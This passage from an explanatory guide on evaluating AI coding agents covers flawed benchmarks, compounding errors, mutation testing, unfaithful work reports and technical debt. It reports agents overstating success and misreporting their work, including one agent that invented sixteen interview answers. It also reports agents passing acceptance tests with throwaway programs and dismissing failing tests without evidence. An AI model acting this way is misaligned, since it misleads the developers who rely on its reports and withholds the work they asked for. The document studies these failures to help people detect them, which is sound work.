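A hidden test can also fail a correct patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of those audited. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the bug report never mentioned, and in 18.8 percent they checked for extra features.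 Another 5.1 percent had other problems.

In one example, the developers of Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, fixed a bug by adding a function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, so a correct patch that doesn't use the same name fails before any check runs. In another, the original change to a mathematics library fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

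A flawed test produces the same pattern in Mehta's results as a misreading of the task. If the agent writes a correct fix five times but the test requires a function name that the task never mentions, the record shows five failed submissions with similar patches. Several models would also fail the same task. Neither Mehta nor OpenAI reports how many of his 50 tasks were among the 138, so the size of the effect has to be estimated.

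OpenAI's percentage implies about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16 percent of the benchmark even if every unaudited task is sound. At that rate, about eight of Mehta's 50 tasks would be flawed. No model ever solved eight of his tasks, though nobody has shown that these are the flawed ones. If all eight are flawed, which is the worst case, removing them raises GPT-5's success rate from 44 to 53 percent and lowers its silent semantic failure rate from 68 to 56 percent. The finding is then weaker but still holds, because another model solved each of GPT-5's remaining 11 problem tasks at least once.

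That last step doesn't always hold, because a model can pass an unfair test from memory. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. In one of its examples, the Astropy task, Claude Opus 4.5 recited the comment and the code that the fix had removed. Memorised fixes make agents look better than they are and unfair tests make them look worse, but the published figures don't show which effect is larger.

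OpenAI recommended that others switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. Some tasks have tests so thin that an incomplete fix can pass, so a silent failure is scored as a success. Human reviewers chose this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks in the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent in a review by AI agents under human supervision.

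*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 19 agents on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. There were twelve tasks that no agent solved, although each required changing at most ten lines in one file and human annotators had rated them as easy. On each of the twelve, the best-performing agent found the right file and wrote a fix that passed the agent's own tests. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that ten of these fixes addressed a symptom rather than the cause.

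One of these bugs doubled a figure's resolution each time someone saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The correct fix was to save the original value, but the best agent instead edited four other files to stop the program from doubling it. This is plausibly a real mistake by the agent, but tasks that no agent can solve are also the most likely to have unfair tests, so the explanation needs checking against the tests for each of the twelve.

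### Errors that the agent builds on

Agents increasingly work through a series of requests, building on code they wrote for earlier ones. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 73 tasks in which a feature grows over two to ten stages. In one task, the agent first adds a command that starts a job, then a command that starts it and waits for the result, then support for files. The agent sees one specification at a time. Hidden tests check each stage, but the agent never learns the results and continues from its existing code, whether or not it passed. The researchers removed tasks with defective tests and reviewed the rest by hand, which addresses some of the problems identified in OpenAI's audit.

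The ten agents passed the first stage in 62.7 percent of runs and ended with a fully working feature in 28.5 percent. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, the figures were 83.6 and 49.3 percent. Agents met a stage's new requirements 70.2 percent of the time when the previous stage had passed and 22.6 percent when it had failed. Task difficulty could explain some of this gap, since hard tasks produce failures at every stage, but the gap stayed large (72.6 against 29.0 percent) when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task.

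In 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so they could often fix the error once they knew about it. They were unlikely to find it because their tests mostly covered the current request. Three language models labelled the stages, including Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview, which was also one of the tested agents. A human reviewer labelled 60 of the stages without seeing the models' answers and agreed with them on 56.

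The study also found that self-tests were poor predictors of hidden-test results. About 74 percent of stages ended with a passing self-test, and 52.7 percent of those met the new requirements, compared with 45.2 percent of stages that ended with a failing self-test. For Claude Opus 5.5, the two figures were 68.6 and 68.1 percent, so its last self-test had almost no predictive value. Passing self-tests were least reliable after a failed stage, when only 24.5 percent of stages that ended with one met the requirements.

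Agents usually dismissed the failures they did see. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It could easily have checked this by seeing whether the same test also failed on the code as it stood at the start of the stage. Agents did so in only 23 of the 321 cases. Some of the dismissals may well have been right, given how often such stages passed the hidden tests, but the agent usually lacked the evidence to know.

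Incomplete testing explains only part of these results. In about two-thirds of stages the agent's checks touched every requirement, yet 45 percent of those stages still failed. A check can cover the right requirement but use the wrong expected answer. Wang and colleagues looked closely at 60 stages that failed even though the agent had checked every requirement, seen its tests pass and inherited no earlier failure. In all 60, the agent had the information it needed but misread or overlooked it. The behaviour required by the first failing hidden test was stated explicitly in a specification in 34 stages, followed from the specifications in 12, and followed from the existing code in 14.

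### When the agent stops too early

*Multi-step SWE* appeared in November 2026 and is harder. Its 69 tasks contain 574 steps, each a job of several hours, such as updating an interpreter for the Lua programming language to the next version of the language. An agent solves a task only if it gets full marks on every step. Nine current models each attempted every task four times. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 18.5 percent, and 38 tasks went unsolved by any model.

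Lack of time explains few of the failures. Only 12 percent of failed steps came within five minutes of their time limit. In a sample of 2,157 steps, the agent reported 52 percent of the failed ones as complete without mentioning any gaps. In another 26 percent, it named a specific problem but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

An agent's statement that a step is complete is weak evidence that it is. Out of 100 typical steps, 65 fail. Agents report completion without naming a gap on about 34 of those failures and 26 of the 35 passes. About 57 percent of steps with such a report (34 of 60) therefore fail, which is eight percentage points below the rate for all steps.

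How well a model's report indicates whether a step passed varies widely between models. When Claude Opus 5.5 reported completion and named no gap, the step failed the hidden check 26 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent across all its steps. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 82 and 86 percent. Much of that difference comes from how often each model fails overall, but Claude's reports were also more informative, because they named a gap in 68 percent of its failed steps. Claude Opus 5.5 also labelled the reports, which may have introduced bias, although it did not know which model had written a report or whether the step had passed.

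These failure rates include steps that may still have produced useful work, because most steps fail if a single check does. In the 18 tasks about making software faster, an agent must produce correct output and beat the speed of a reference solution. In 88.2 percent of the failed steps in these tasks, the output was correct and only the speed fell short. A developer who wanted faster software might still have accepted many of these results.

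Errors also accumulate in *Multi-step SWE*, where agents passed 70.2 percent of steps that followed a passed step and 14.1 percent of steps that followed a failed one. The first figure matches the one from Wang and colleagues by coincidence, since the tasks and the marking differ. Most checks in *Multi-step SWE* also retest earlier behaviour, which makes it harder to pass a step after an earlier failure. Developers have good reason to test before sending the next request, because a fault in step one is easy to fix while it affects one piece of code, and the agent is unlikely to bring it up later.

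The length of a run is a weak sign of silent failure. Mehta found that silent failures were somewhat more common in short runs, but the correlation was weak (−0.26). Mehtiyev and Assunção found opposite patterns in a single dataset, depending on the comparison. Each agent took longer on the tasks it failed, because those tasks were harder, but among agents attempting the same task, the successful ones took about 10 percent more steps. In *Multi-step SWE*, passing and failing runs of the same step by the same model lasted about equally long.

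### Checks that do not share the agent's reading

*Multi-step SWE* compared passing and failing runs of the same steps and found that they differed mainly in what the agent checked its work against. Successful agents tended to check their work against something independent of their own understanding.

One task was to build software for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. A passing run by Claude Opus 5.5 obtained BoGo, an established suite that checks whether a program follows the protocol, and fixed the bugs it exposed. A failing run by Gemini 4 Argon tested only against OpenSSL, a widely used TLS program. OpenSSL is also an independent reference, but connecting to one program that follows the protocol correctly tests much less of the protocol than a suite full of unusual cases does.

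Comparing new behaviour with old caught an error in a task to move a web application to newer technology. In one run, GPT-6 Astra upgraded one of the application's libraries without being asked, and two web requests then went to the wrong place. In another run, the agent made the same upgrade, but it compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and reversed the change. It could do this without understanding the library, because it only had to notice a change in behaviour that should have stayed the same.

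Agents can also compare two versions of their own output. In a task about the data that debugging tools use, a passing run built the same programs in an older and a newer format and checked that both gave the same information. This comparison exposes an error that a failing run did not fix.

These cases are hand-picked, and the study doesn't report how often such checks led to success. Stronger runs may have done everything better, including testing. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation solved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.50 across 19 agents, though one agent solved 78 percent with almost no validation. They measured how much agents checked, but the *Multi-step SWE* cases suggest that the source of the expected answer matters more.

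Even an independent test suite covers only part of the job. One agent in *Multi-step SWE* built software to lay out web pages, and the software passed every test the agent could see. Two of those tests covered floating elements, which other content flows around. The hidden suite had 22 such tests, and the software got the sizes of floating elements wrong.

An agent that can see the final tests may pass them without building what was asked for. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents were asked to write a software library. When they could run the acceptance tests as they worked, they passed them with a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. Without those tests, they built too little of the library. A sensible compromise is to give the agent some of the tests and withhold the rest.

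For the spreadsheet, the easiest check is to export the same month with the old and the new code and compare the files. If only the total should change, the missing rows will be obvious. The comparison won't reveal the misspelled orders, so the developer still needs the bookkeeper's total to detect them. The developer can do both checks without reading any code, but they don't show whether the code is secure or easy to change.

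### Testing the tests

A passing test suite means little if it would also pass on broken code. Mutation testing measures this by breaking the code on purpose. A tool makes a small change to the program and runs the tests on the altered version, called a mutant. The tests have "killed" the mutant if at least one of them fails; otherwise, it has survived. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes the mutation score as the share of mutants that the tests kill.

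Test data for the version of the export that skips cancelled orders could contain a paid order, a cancelled order and another paid order. One test checks that the spreadsheet has at least one row. A better test checks that it contains exactly the two paid orders.

| Deliberate change to the export code | "At least one row" | "Exactly the two paid orders" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the line that skips cancelled orders | Passes | Fails |
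| Export only the cancelled orders | Passes | Fails |
| Stop at the first cancelled order | Passes | Fails |

The weak test scores zero out of three, and the better one scores three out of three. Both run the line that skips cancelled orders, so a coverage report would show no difference between them on that line, because it records only which lines the tests run.

Agents do write tests like the weak one. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test writing, describes a case in which GPT-5.4 tested a function that processes incoming mail, using only messages that the program had already seen. The correct result for those messages is zero, so when the researchers replaced the function with an instruction to return zero, the tests still passed. A good test would have used unread messages and checked that the program marked them as read. In general, the agents checked what a function should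 do, but rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged, which is where broken constraints and overreach cause harm.

Some test files contain no explicit assertions, the statements that compare a result with an expected value. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) point out in *All Smoke, No Alarm* that such tests run the code but don't verify its behaviour. If a project only requires each change to come with a test file, its maintainers will overestimate how well the tests protect it.

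Other tests replace part of the program with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents are more likely than other contributors to add mocks, which may make their tests worse at catching faults in how real components interact. For example, if a mock of the order database returns only the modern spelling of "cancelled", tests that use it don't check whether the program handles the old one.

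Mutation testing can't reveal missing code, because it only introduces faults into code that exists. The better export test kills all three mutants, yet it passes even when the export includes orders marked "canceled". A high score also doesn't mean that the tests check for the right behavior. If the bookkeeper needed the cancelled rows, the better test would enforce the mistake more strictly than the weak one. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) describes agent-written suites that passed while their assertions preserved an error in the code.

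The method is useful within those limits, and several companies have adopted it. Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026) reports that it found a serious flaw in a financial program, one that coverage figures had missed and that would have let attackers drain funds. The security firm was announcing its own mutation tools at the time, and it acknowledges that such tools have historically been slow. Atlassian uses the method on backend code for Jira, where a pull request must reach a set mutation score before anyone can merge it. The export change, with its better test, would meet that requirement whether or not the bookkeeper wanted the rows.

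## Reading the agent's account of its own work

A developer who returns to a task after an hour usually starts with the agent's report. It may also be the last thing they read before accepting the work, especially if they rarely look at the code. An agent that takes over in a new session relies on the same report because it has no memory of the earlier session. An error missed at this point may never be caught, since whoever continues the work will read the report instead of retracing the first agent's steps.

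*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, by Wenhao Yang and colleagues, calls a claim unfaithful if it is false or goes beyond what the agent's own records support. In the paper's opening example, a developer complained of errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that creates tables, and wrote that the tables would now exist before anything needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The routine was discarding every chunk of database commands that began with a comment, and all of them did, so the agent's change had no effect.

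The quality of an agent's report is separate from the quality of its code. An unfaithful claim may still be true, if the agent was right without having the evidence, and an agent can fail at a task and report the failure faithfully.

### What agents misreport

To find reliable examples, Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of the complaints that Tang and colleagues had classified under inaccurate self-reporting. They kept the cases in which the developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error, which gave them 395 claims. Because an agent may admit to an error it didn't make if the developer is mistaken, they also compared each claim with the session's records. They could not settle 56 of the claims from the records. The other 339 fall into four categories.

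| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent added a dropdown to one form and reported that all changes were in place, but other controls on the page still used text boxes |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without having isolated it as the cause |
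| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because a few claims belong to more than one category.

Overstated success takes three forms, which occasionally overlap. In 110 claims, part of the promised work was missing, as with the dropdown. In 71 claims, the code did not work under a condition the promise covered. One agent raised a service's default search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the developer to refresh the page to see everything, but the page's code still requested 100, so the new default never applied. In 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. One agent repairing a plugin tested its startup with a mock in place of the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent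 wrote that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the developer's next attempt.

The same mistake can happen with a single line of output. One agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting, and filtered out everything except a summary line showing that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but the summary shows only that the check ran. A later run found a formatting error and printed the same kind of summary beside it.

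The 69.3 percent figure is based only on errors that developers noticed and agents admitted. A developer soon finds out that a plugin still hangs, but may never learn that the agent's explanation of a bug was wrong. Overstated success could therefore be a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of those that were noticed and admitted.

### Two genuine results that proved something else

Two cases show how this happens. In the first, a developer asked an agent to resolve the conflicts in a pull request from an outside contributor, who had worked in a fork, a separate copy of the project. The agent merged the two versions of the code, saved the result as a commit, and ran 225 tests, which all passed. It then pushed a branch, uploading the commit to the server, and reported "Done."

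The developer saw that the pull request still showed conflicts. A pull request tracks one branch in one repository, in this case a branch in the contributor's fork. The agent had created a new branch in the main project instead. When challenged, it first pushed again under the branch name it expected, which changed nothing. It then found that it had been using the wrong repository, connected to the fork and pushed the commit there. A final check showed that the pull request contained the commit and could merge cleanly.

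The tests could not have exposed this error, because they checked the merged code, which was fine. The push had also succeeded. But the pull request's page lists the latest commit it contains, and comparing that commit with the one the agent had just made would have shown that the pull request did not include the agent's work.

In the second case, an agent pushed a fix to a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". It had a health check result to support this, but the result listed an older commit. Later checks showed that the new build had not started and that the healthy result came from the old process, which was still running.

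The agent could have caught this without another check, because every commit has its own identifier and the one in the health result was not the fix's. An automatic monitor that looked only for the word "healthy" would have accepted the report, as would a developer who opened the service and found it working. If the fix was meant to close a security hole, the hole would have stayed open while everyone believed it was closed.

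### What a challenged claim costs

Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases from the first misleading report to the last action that dealt with the problem. On average, this took 4.29 messages from the developer and 12.71 minutes of agent time. The medians are lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, because a few long cases raise the averages. In the slowest tenth of cases, the agent worked for more than 32 minutes.

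The minutes cover only the agent's responses and the commands it ran, not the time developers spent reading, testing and typing, so the real delay was longer. But much of the agent's time went into work that the task required anyway, such as pushing the merged code to the right place. With an honest first report, the developer would not have had to discover that this work was unfinished, but it would still have needed doing.

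Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28 percent of their messages in cases where the agent gave a false report of its work, compared with 17.90 percent in a random sample from other sessions. The rate was still 30.71 percent after excluding the messages that first raised the problem. Broken software frustrates developers even when the agent reports it accurately, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the false report.

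### How often reports contain unfaithful claims

Cases that begin with a complaint can't show how common the problem is, so Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random. They took one report from each session where they could, which left 435 reports about work. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the records that preceded it, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24 percent. Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 two, and 57 three or more.

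The researchers counted a claim as unfaithful only if there was evidence against it or it clearly went further than the records. The lack of a test was not enough by itself. They also did not count claims they could not settle, so the true share of unfaithful reports in this sample may be higher. This share does not measure how often the work failed, because a wrong file count is enough to put a report among the 162.

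*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, reports a much smaller number, with severe overselling in 1.8 percent of SWE-chat sessions. Transluce defines overselling as giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the transcript supports. To look for this and other behaviours, it had Claude Opus 5 judge about 8,600 session transcripts, some from SWE-chat and some from its own staff's work.

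Most of the difference between 1.8 and 37 percent arises because the lower figure counts only severe overselling. Overselling counts as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as an untested change going live. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a developer about a design, but the tool for asking questions was broken and every answer came back empty. The agent invented all sixteen answers, saved them in a file of settled decisions and presented them to the developer, who was baffled. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it could not get past the sign-in page to see it. When Transluce counted overselling of any severity, the share rose to 34.7 percent of 4,788 sessions.

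That is close to 37.24 percent, but the two studies did not count the same thing. Yang and colleagues judged one report from each session. Transluce judged each session at its worst moment, including pull request descriptions and commit messages, which gives an agent more chances to oversell and should raise the figure. But it excluded claims that would not mislead a reasonable user and claims the agent could not easily have corrected from what it knew, which should lower the figure. For example, an agent that promised a search limit of 20,000 without noticing the setting that overrode it might count in one study and not the other. Because these differences work in opposite directions, some of the agreement is luck. The two samples also come from the same collection of logs.

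Overselling was far less common in Transluce's own sessions, appearing in 5.7 percent of them and reaching a severe level in 0.1 percent. The developers and tasks were different, and the study was not designed to explain the gap. A company that wants to know how often its agents oversell would have to look at its own logs.

The severe rate is probably an undercount. The judge had instructions to count a case as severe only if the transcript contained strong evidence, and a transcript often doesn't show what happened to the code afterwards. Transluce also found it hard to detect when an agent misled by omission, because that meant checking the whole session for things that should have been there.

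### What reports leave out

A report can mislead by leaving things out, even if every sentence in it is true. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much agents omit from their final reports. Of the 5,851 sessions in the first release of SWE-chat, they studied the 5,115 that had both a final report and a log of actions. They matched each claim in the report to at most one action, such as reading a file or running a command. On average, agents mentioned 9.4 percent of their actions.

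This is less alarming than it sounds, because a typical report is too short to cover most of a session's actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so four claims can cover at most 7 percent of 59 actions. Few developers want to read about every file the agent opened. The share of omitted actions is also a weak sign of bad work, since it was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code.

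An attempt to measure false claims, rather than omissions, in the same sessions failed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to classify whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules could not settle. They then labelled 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's labels. The model labelled 67 percent of the 99 as supported, while the human coding put the figure at only 36 percent. The two sets of labels agreed on 56 percent of the claims. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

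Overall, the model classified 35.3 percent of claims as unsupported, and the researchers rightly draw no conclusion from this figure. It doesn't confirm the 37.24 percent above, which is a share of reports rather than claims. The failed check also affects the omission figure, because the same model supplied some of the matches. The model erred in the agents' favor, so it probably counted too many actions as mentioned.

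The hand-labelled examples are more useful than the rate. One agent wrote that all tests passed, but its log contained only searches through test files. Another reported pushing its changes, but its log ended with a command that only displays the project's state. A third claimed to have created a pull request when it had only inspected existing test runs. A developer could have caught any of these by searching the log for one command.

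In general, agents' reports were no closer to their original plans than to the logs of their actions. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. A report that matches the plan a developer approved therefore does not confirm that the agent followed it. The comparison is rough because it reduces plans, logs and reports to six types of action, and sorting errors could produce some of the pattern.

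*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the details missing from agents' reports matter. It uses 4,799 questions about agents' work on 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, covering topics such as failures, progress, decisions and remaining risks. A model that read only the reports scored 52.0 percent, and the same model scored 92.7 percent when it read the full record. On 30 tasks where the final fix passed the hidden tests, the scores were 57.1 and 91.9 percent, so failed work does not fully explain the gap.

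The full record scored high partly because the questions came from it and the researchers dropped those that could not be answered from it. Some of the questions would also not interest a developer, so two other models rated a sample of 200 for relevance to someone supervising the work. On the questions that both rated relevant, the scores were 55.3 percent from the reports and 91.4 percent from the full record, a gap nearly as large as the overall one.

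One of the missing details was a risk in Django, a framework for building websites. The agent had worked out that, with certain custom user accounts, changing a password on one device could cause a server error on another instead of a normal logout. Its progress reports did not explain this, so a developer who read them would have had no reason to ask about it.

More often, the agent mentioned the subject but gave too little detail to be useful. Two human annotators classified 55 and 59 percent of the missing information this way. Adding a bare mention of an event to a report did not improve the answers, but adding evidence from the record raised the score by 19 percentage points. That gain is probably an overestimate, because the researchers could see the correct answers when they chose the evidence. When a model rewrote whole reports from the full record without making them longer, the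 score rose by about eight points. Agents could therefore write somewhat better reports at the same length, but a short report will always omit most of the record.

### Checking reports with a model

Yang and colleagues also built a checker called FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It splits a report into claims, compares each with the records from before the report, and gives a verdict with the evidence. Its instructions draw on the four categories of error. For comparison, they gave the same model the same report and records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

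Three measures describe the results. Precision is the share of the checker's alarms that are right. Recall is the share of the unfaithful claims that it catches. F1 combines the two and is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. About one in five of the claims, or 484, were unfaithful. This count and the others in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

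| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| False alarms, of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 for faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. Because both methods do well on faithful claims, it understates the difference between them for a developer who mainly wants to find errors. The plain request missed 195 of the 484 unfaithful claims, while FaithDetector missed 63.

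The errors also cluster. Reports with one or two unfaithful claims account for at most 148 of the 484, so at least 336 come from the 57 reports with three or more. A developer who has found two false claims in a report has reason to distrust the rest.

In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scroll, but the code instead fetched more items when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector caught the difference and the plain request did not. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because the file had not existed before and the command normally creates it.

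These results may not carry over to other settings. FaithDetector's categories and the reports used to test it both came from SWE-chat, so they share that collection's biases, even though the researchers excluded the sessions they had used during development. The researchers also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector. The comparison does not prove that the categories made the difference, because FaithDetector also had to check the claims one by one and cite evidence, which the plain request did not require.

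This kind of checker can only compare a report with the records. In the export example, the agent writes that cancelled orders no longer appear, and every record it has seen uses the modern spelling. FaithDetector would probably accept that claim, even though old cancelled orders still appear.

### An order for checking a report

Developers can use the same approach by hand. In *Multi-step SWE*, most of the steps that agents reported as complete without naming a gap still failed, so the check should be routine, whether or not a report looks suspicious. The order below is based on the cases above, but nobody has yet tested whether it helps developers make better decisions.

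The first step is to split the report into separate claims. Suppose the agent writes: "Cancelled orders no longer appear in the monthly export. All fourteen tests pass, and the fix is live." Those are three claims, and evidence for one does not support the others. The developer can ignore the report's tone and words such as "Done", unless "Done" is the only claim. In that case the developer has to go back to the request and list what it required.

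For each claim, the developer then asks what record would exist if it were true. If the agent says it took an action, the log should contain a matching command. If it reports a result, the developer needs the full output of the check that established it rather than the agent's summary. If it explains a bug, the developer needs a test that rules out the other likely causes.

Finally, the developer checks whether the record covers the right target, version and conditions. The agent that reported "Done" had the wrong target, and the one that reported a healthy service had the wrong version. The plugin test ran under the wrong conditions because it never started the real program.

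| Claim about the export | Record that would support it | Target, version and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled orders no longer appear | A newly exported file | Did the edited code produce it, from real orders that include some from the old system? |
| All fourteen tests pass | The full output of the last test run | Did the run come after the last edit, and did it include every test? |
| The fix is live | The commit identifier of the running program | Is it the commit that contains the fix, on the server the bookkeeper uses? |

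Yang and colleagues suggest concentrating checks on the claims that determine what people accept, merge, deploy or build on. If someone is about to announce that a fix is live, checking that claim is more urgent than checking a count of to-do files.

This procedure tests what the agent wrote and can't reveal what it left out. To find omissions, the developer can ask the agent which attempts failed, what it worked around and what it did not test. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, agents correctly answered 93.6 percent of questions about their own work, including many that their reports did not cover. Those questions were specific, and a developer who doesn't know about a problem can only ask in general terms, so the answers may be less complete. The answers are also new claims, and the important ones need the same check against the records.

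## Inspecting the code: technical debt, security flaws and hidden errors

The export could pass every test, match the bookkeeper's total and come with an honest report, and still cause trouble later. The next change to it might take a week instead of an hour. A stranger might be able to download private files through it, or it might fill the spreadsheet with invented numbers when an outside service is down. Behavioural tests seldom catch such problems, because they usually run the program with ordinary input while everything it depends on is working. Someone has to inspect the code, or run a tool that does, to find them.

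### How technical debt builds up

Technical debt is code that works now but makes later changes slower, more expensive or riskier. Most benchmarks can't detect it, because nobody builds on the agent's solution after the tests have run. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead had agents repeatedly extend their own programs.

The benchmark contains 36 problems with 196 checkpoints, between three and eight per problem. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and the files it left at the previous one, but not the earlier conversation. The specification describes only the program's external behaviour, so the agent decides how to organise the code. The agent never sees the tests. In one problem, it first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add two more languages, then patterns that match the structure of code, then automatic fixes, and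 finally another three languages. An agent that built the first version around Python alone has to rework much of it, while one that kept the language-specific parts separate can add to them.

In another problem, Claude Opus 4.7 started with argparse, a standard Python library that handles each command-line option in about one line. By the eighth checkpoint it had dropped the library and was reading seven options by hand, with two nearly identical branches for each. The code below follows the same pattern, with options for the shop's export:

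```python
if tok == "--month":
    month = argv[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif tok.startswith("--month="):
    month = tok[len("--month="):]
    i += 1
elif tok == "--format":
    file_format = argv[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif tok.startswith("--format="):
    file_format = tok[len("--format="):]
    i += 1
```

Each new option needs another six lines, and changing how the program reads options means editing every pair of branches. The function containing Opus's version grew from 38 to 240 lines. A test of whether the options work would pass on both this version and the tidy one.

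Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of deterioration. Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = (lines that a rule flags as wasteful, or that duplicate other code) ÷ (all lines of code)

They wrote 137 rules to identify wasteful lines, such as those that store a value in a variable the program uses only once. A line that matches several rules counts once.

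Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. It builds on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly one plus the number of decisions in it. Each function gets a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code in the function)

structural erosion = (mass of functions with complexity above 10) ÷ (mass of all functions)

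In a small program, a single edit can change erosion a lot. Suppose the export program has one function of 64 lines with a complexity of 14, and three functions of 16 lines with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 14 × 8 = 112 and each small one has a mass of 4 × 4 = 16, so erosion is 112 ÷ 160, or 0.70. Splitting the large function into two, with complexities of 7 and 8, would reduce erosion to zero, although the program's decision logic would stay the same.

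Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 at the start of a problem to 23.7 at the end. No agent got through a whole problem without failing a test. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8 percent of checkpoints, including the tests carried over from earlier ones. (Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the leaderboard of the company that helped fund the work, gives 14.29 percent, a difference of one checkpoint.)

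The data hardly support the idea that tangled code caused the failures. The correlation between erosion at one checkpoint and the pass rate at the next was practically zero, at −0.018. Erosion predicted the cost of the next checkpoint slightly better, with a correlation of 0.167. The number of lines predicted both outcomes better than erosion did, at −0.212 for the pass rate and 0.502 for cost. Debt may take more than eight rounds of changes to do damage, and the specifications in a problem may not get harder at an even pace. The benchmark provides good evidence that agents' code becomes more tangled, but only weak evidence about how this affects later work.

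### How agents' code compares with human projects

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories, taking up to 30 commits from the history of each.

| | Agents | Human-maintained repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average structural erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
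| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub had an average erosion of 0.33, slightly below the 0.37 of projects with more than 10,000 stars, so the gap does not come from comparing agents with famous, well-kept projects.

The bottom two rows are harder to interpret because agent steps and human steps differ. An agent's step adds a whole feature to a young program. A step in a human project covers all the changes between two sampled commits, which could be a one-line fix or several years of work. The table therefore doesn't show that agents create debt five times as fast for the same amount of work.

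The verbosity figures are also likely to be biased against agents, because Orlanski and colleagues based their rules for wasteful lines partly on code that agents had written. The rules may therefore catch agents' bad habits more often than humans'. They contribute much of the total. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, they flag 24.9 percent of GPT 5.5's lines, while duplicated code accounts for only 4.7 percent. The bias has less effect on the growth in verbosity, which came almost entirely from duplication. Over a run, duplication rose by 96 percent, while the density of flagged lines rose by 0.3 percent.

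Even duplication is not always a fault. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library of AI models, has a verbosity of 0.451, about the same as the average agent's code. Orlanski and colleagues attribute this to the library's separate implementation for each family of models. Maintainers of such a library may prefer some repetition to shared code that ties all the models together.

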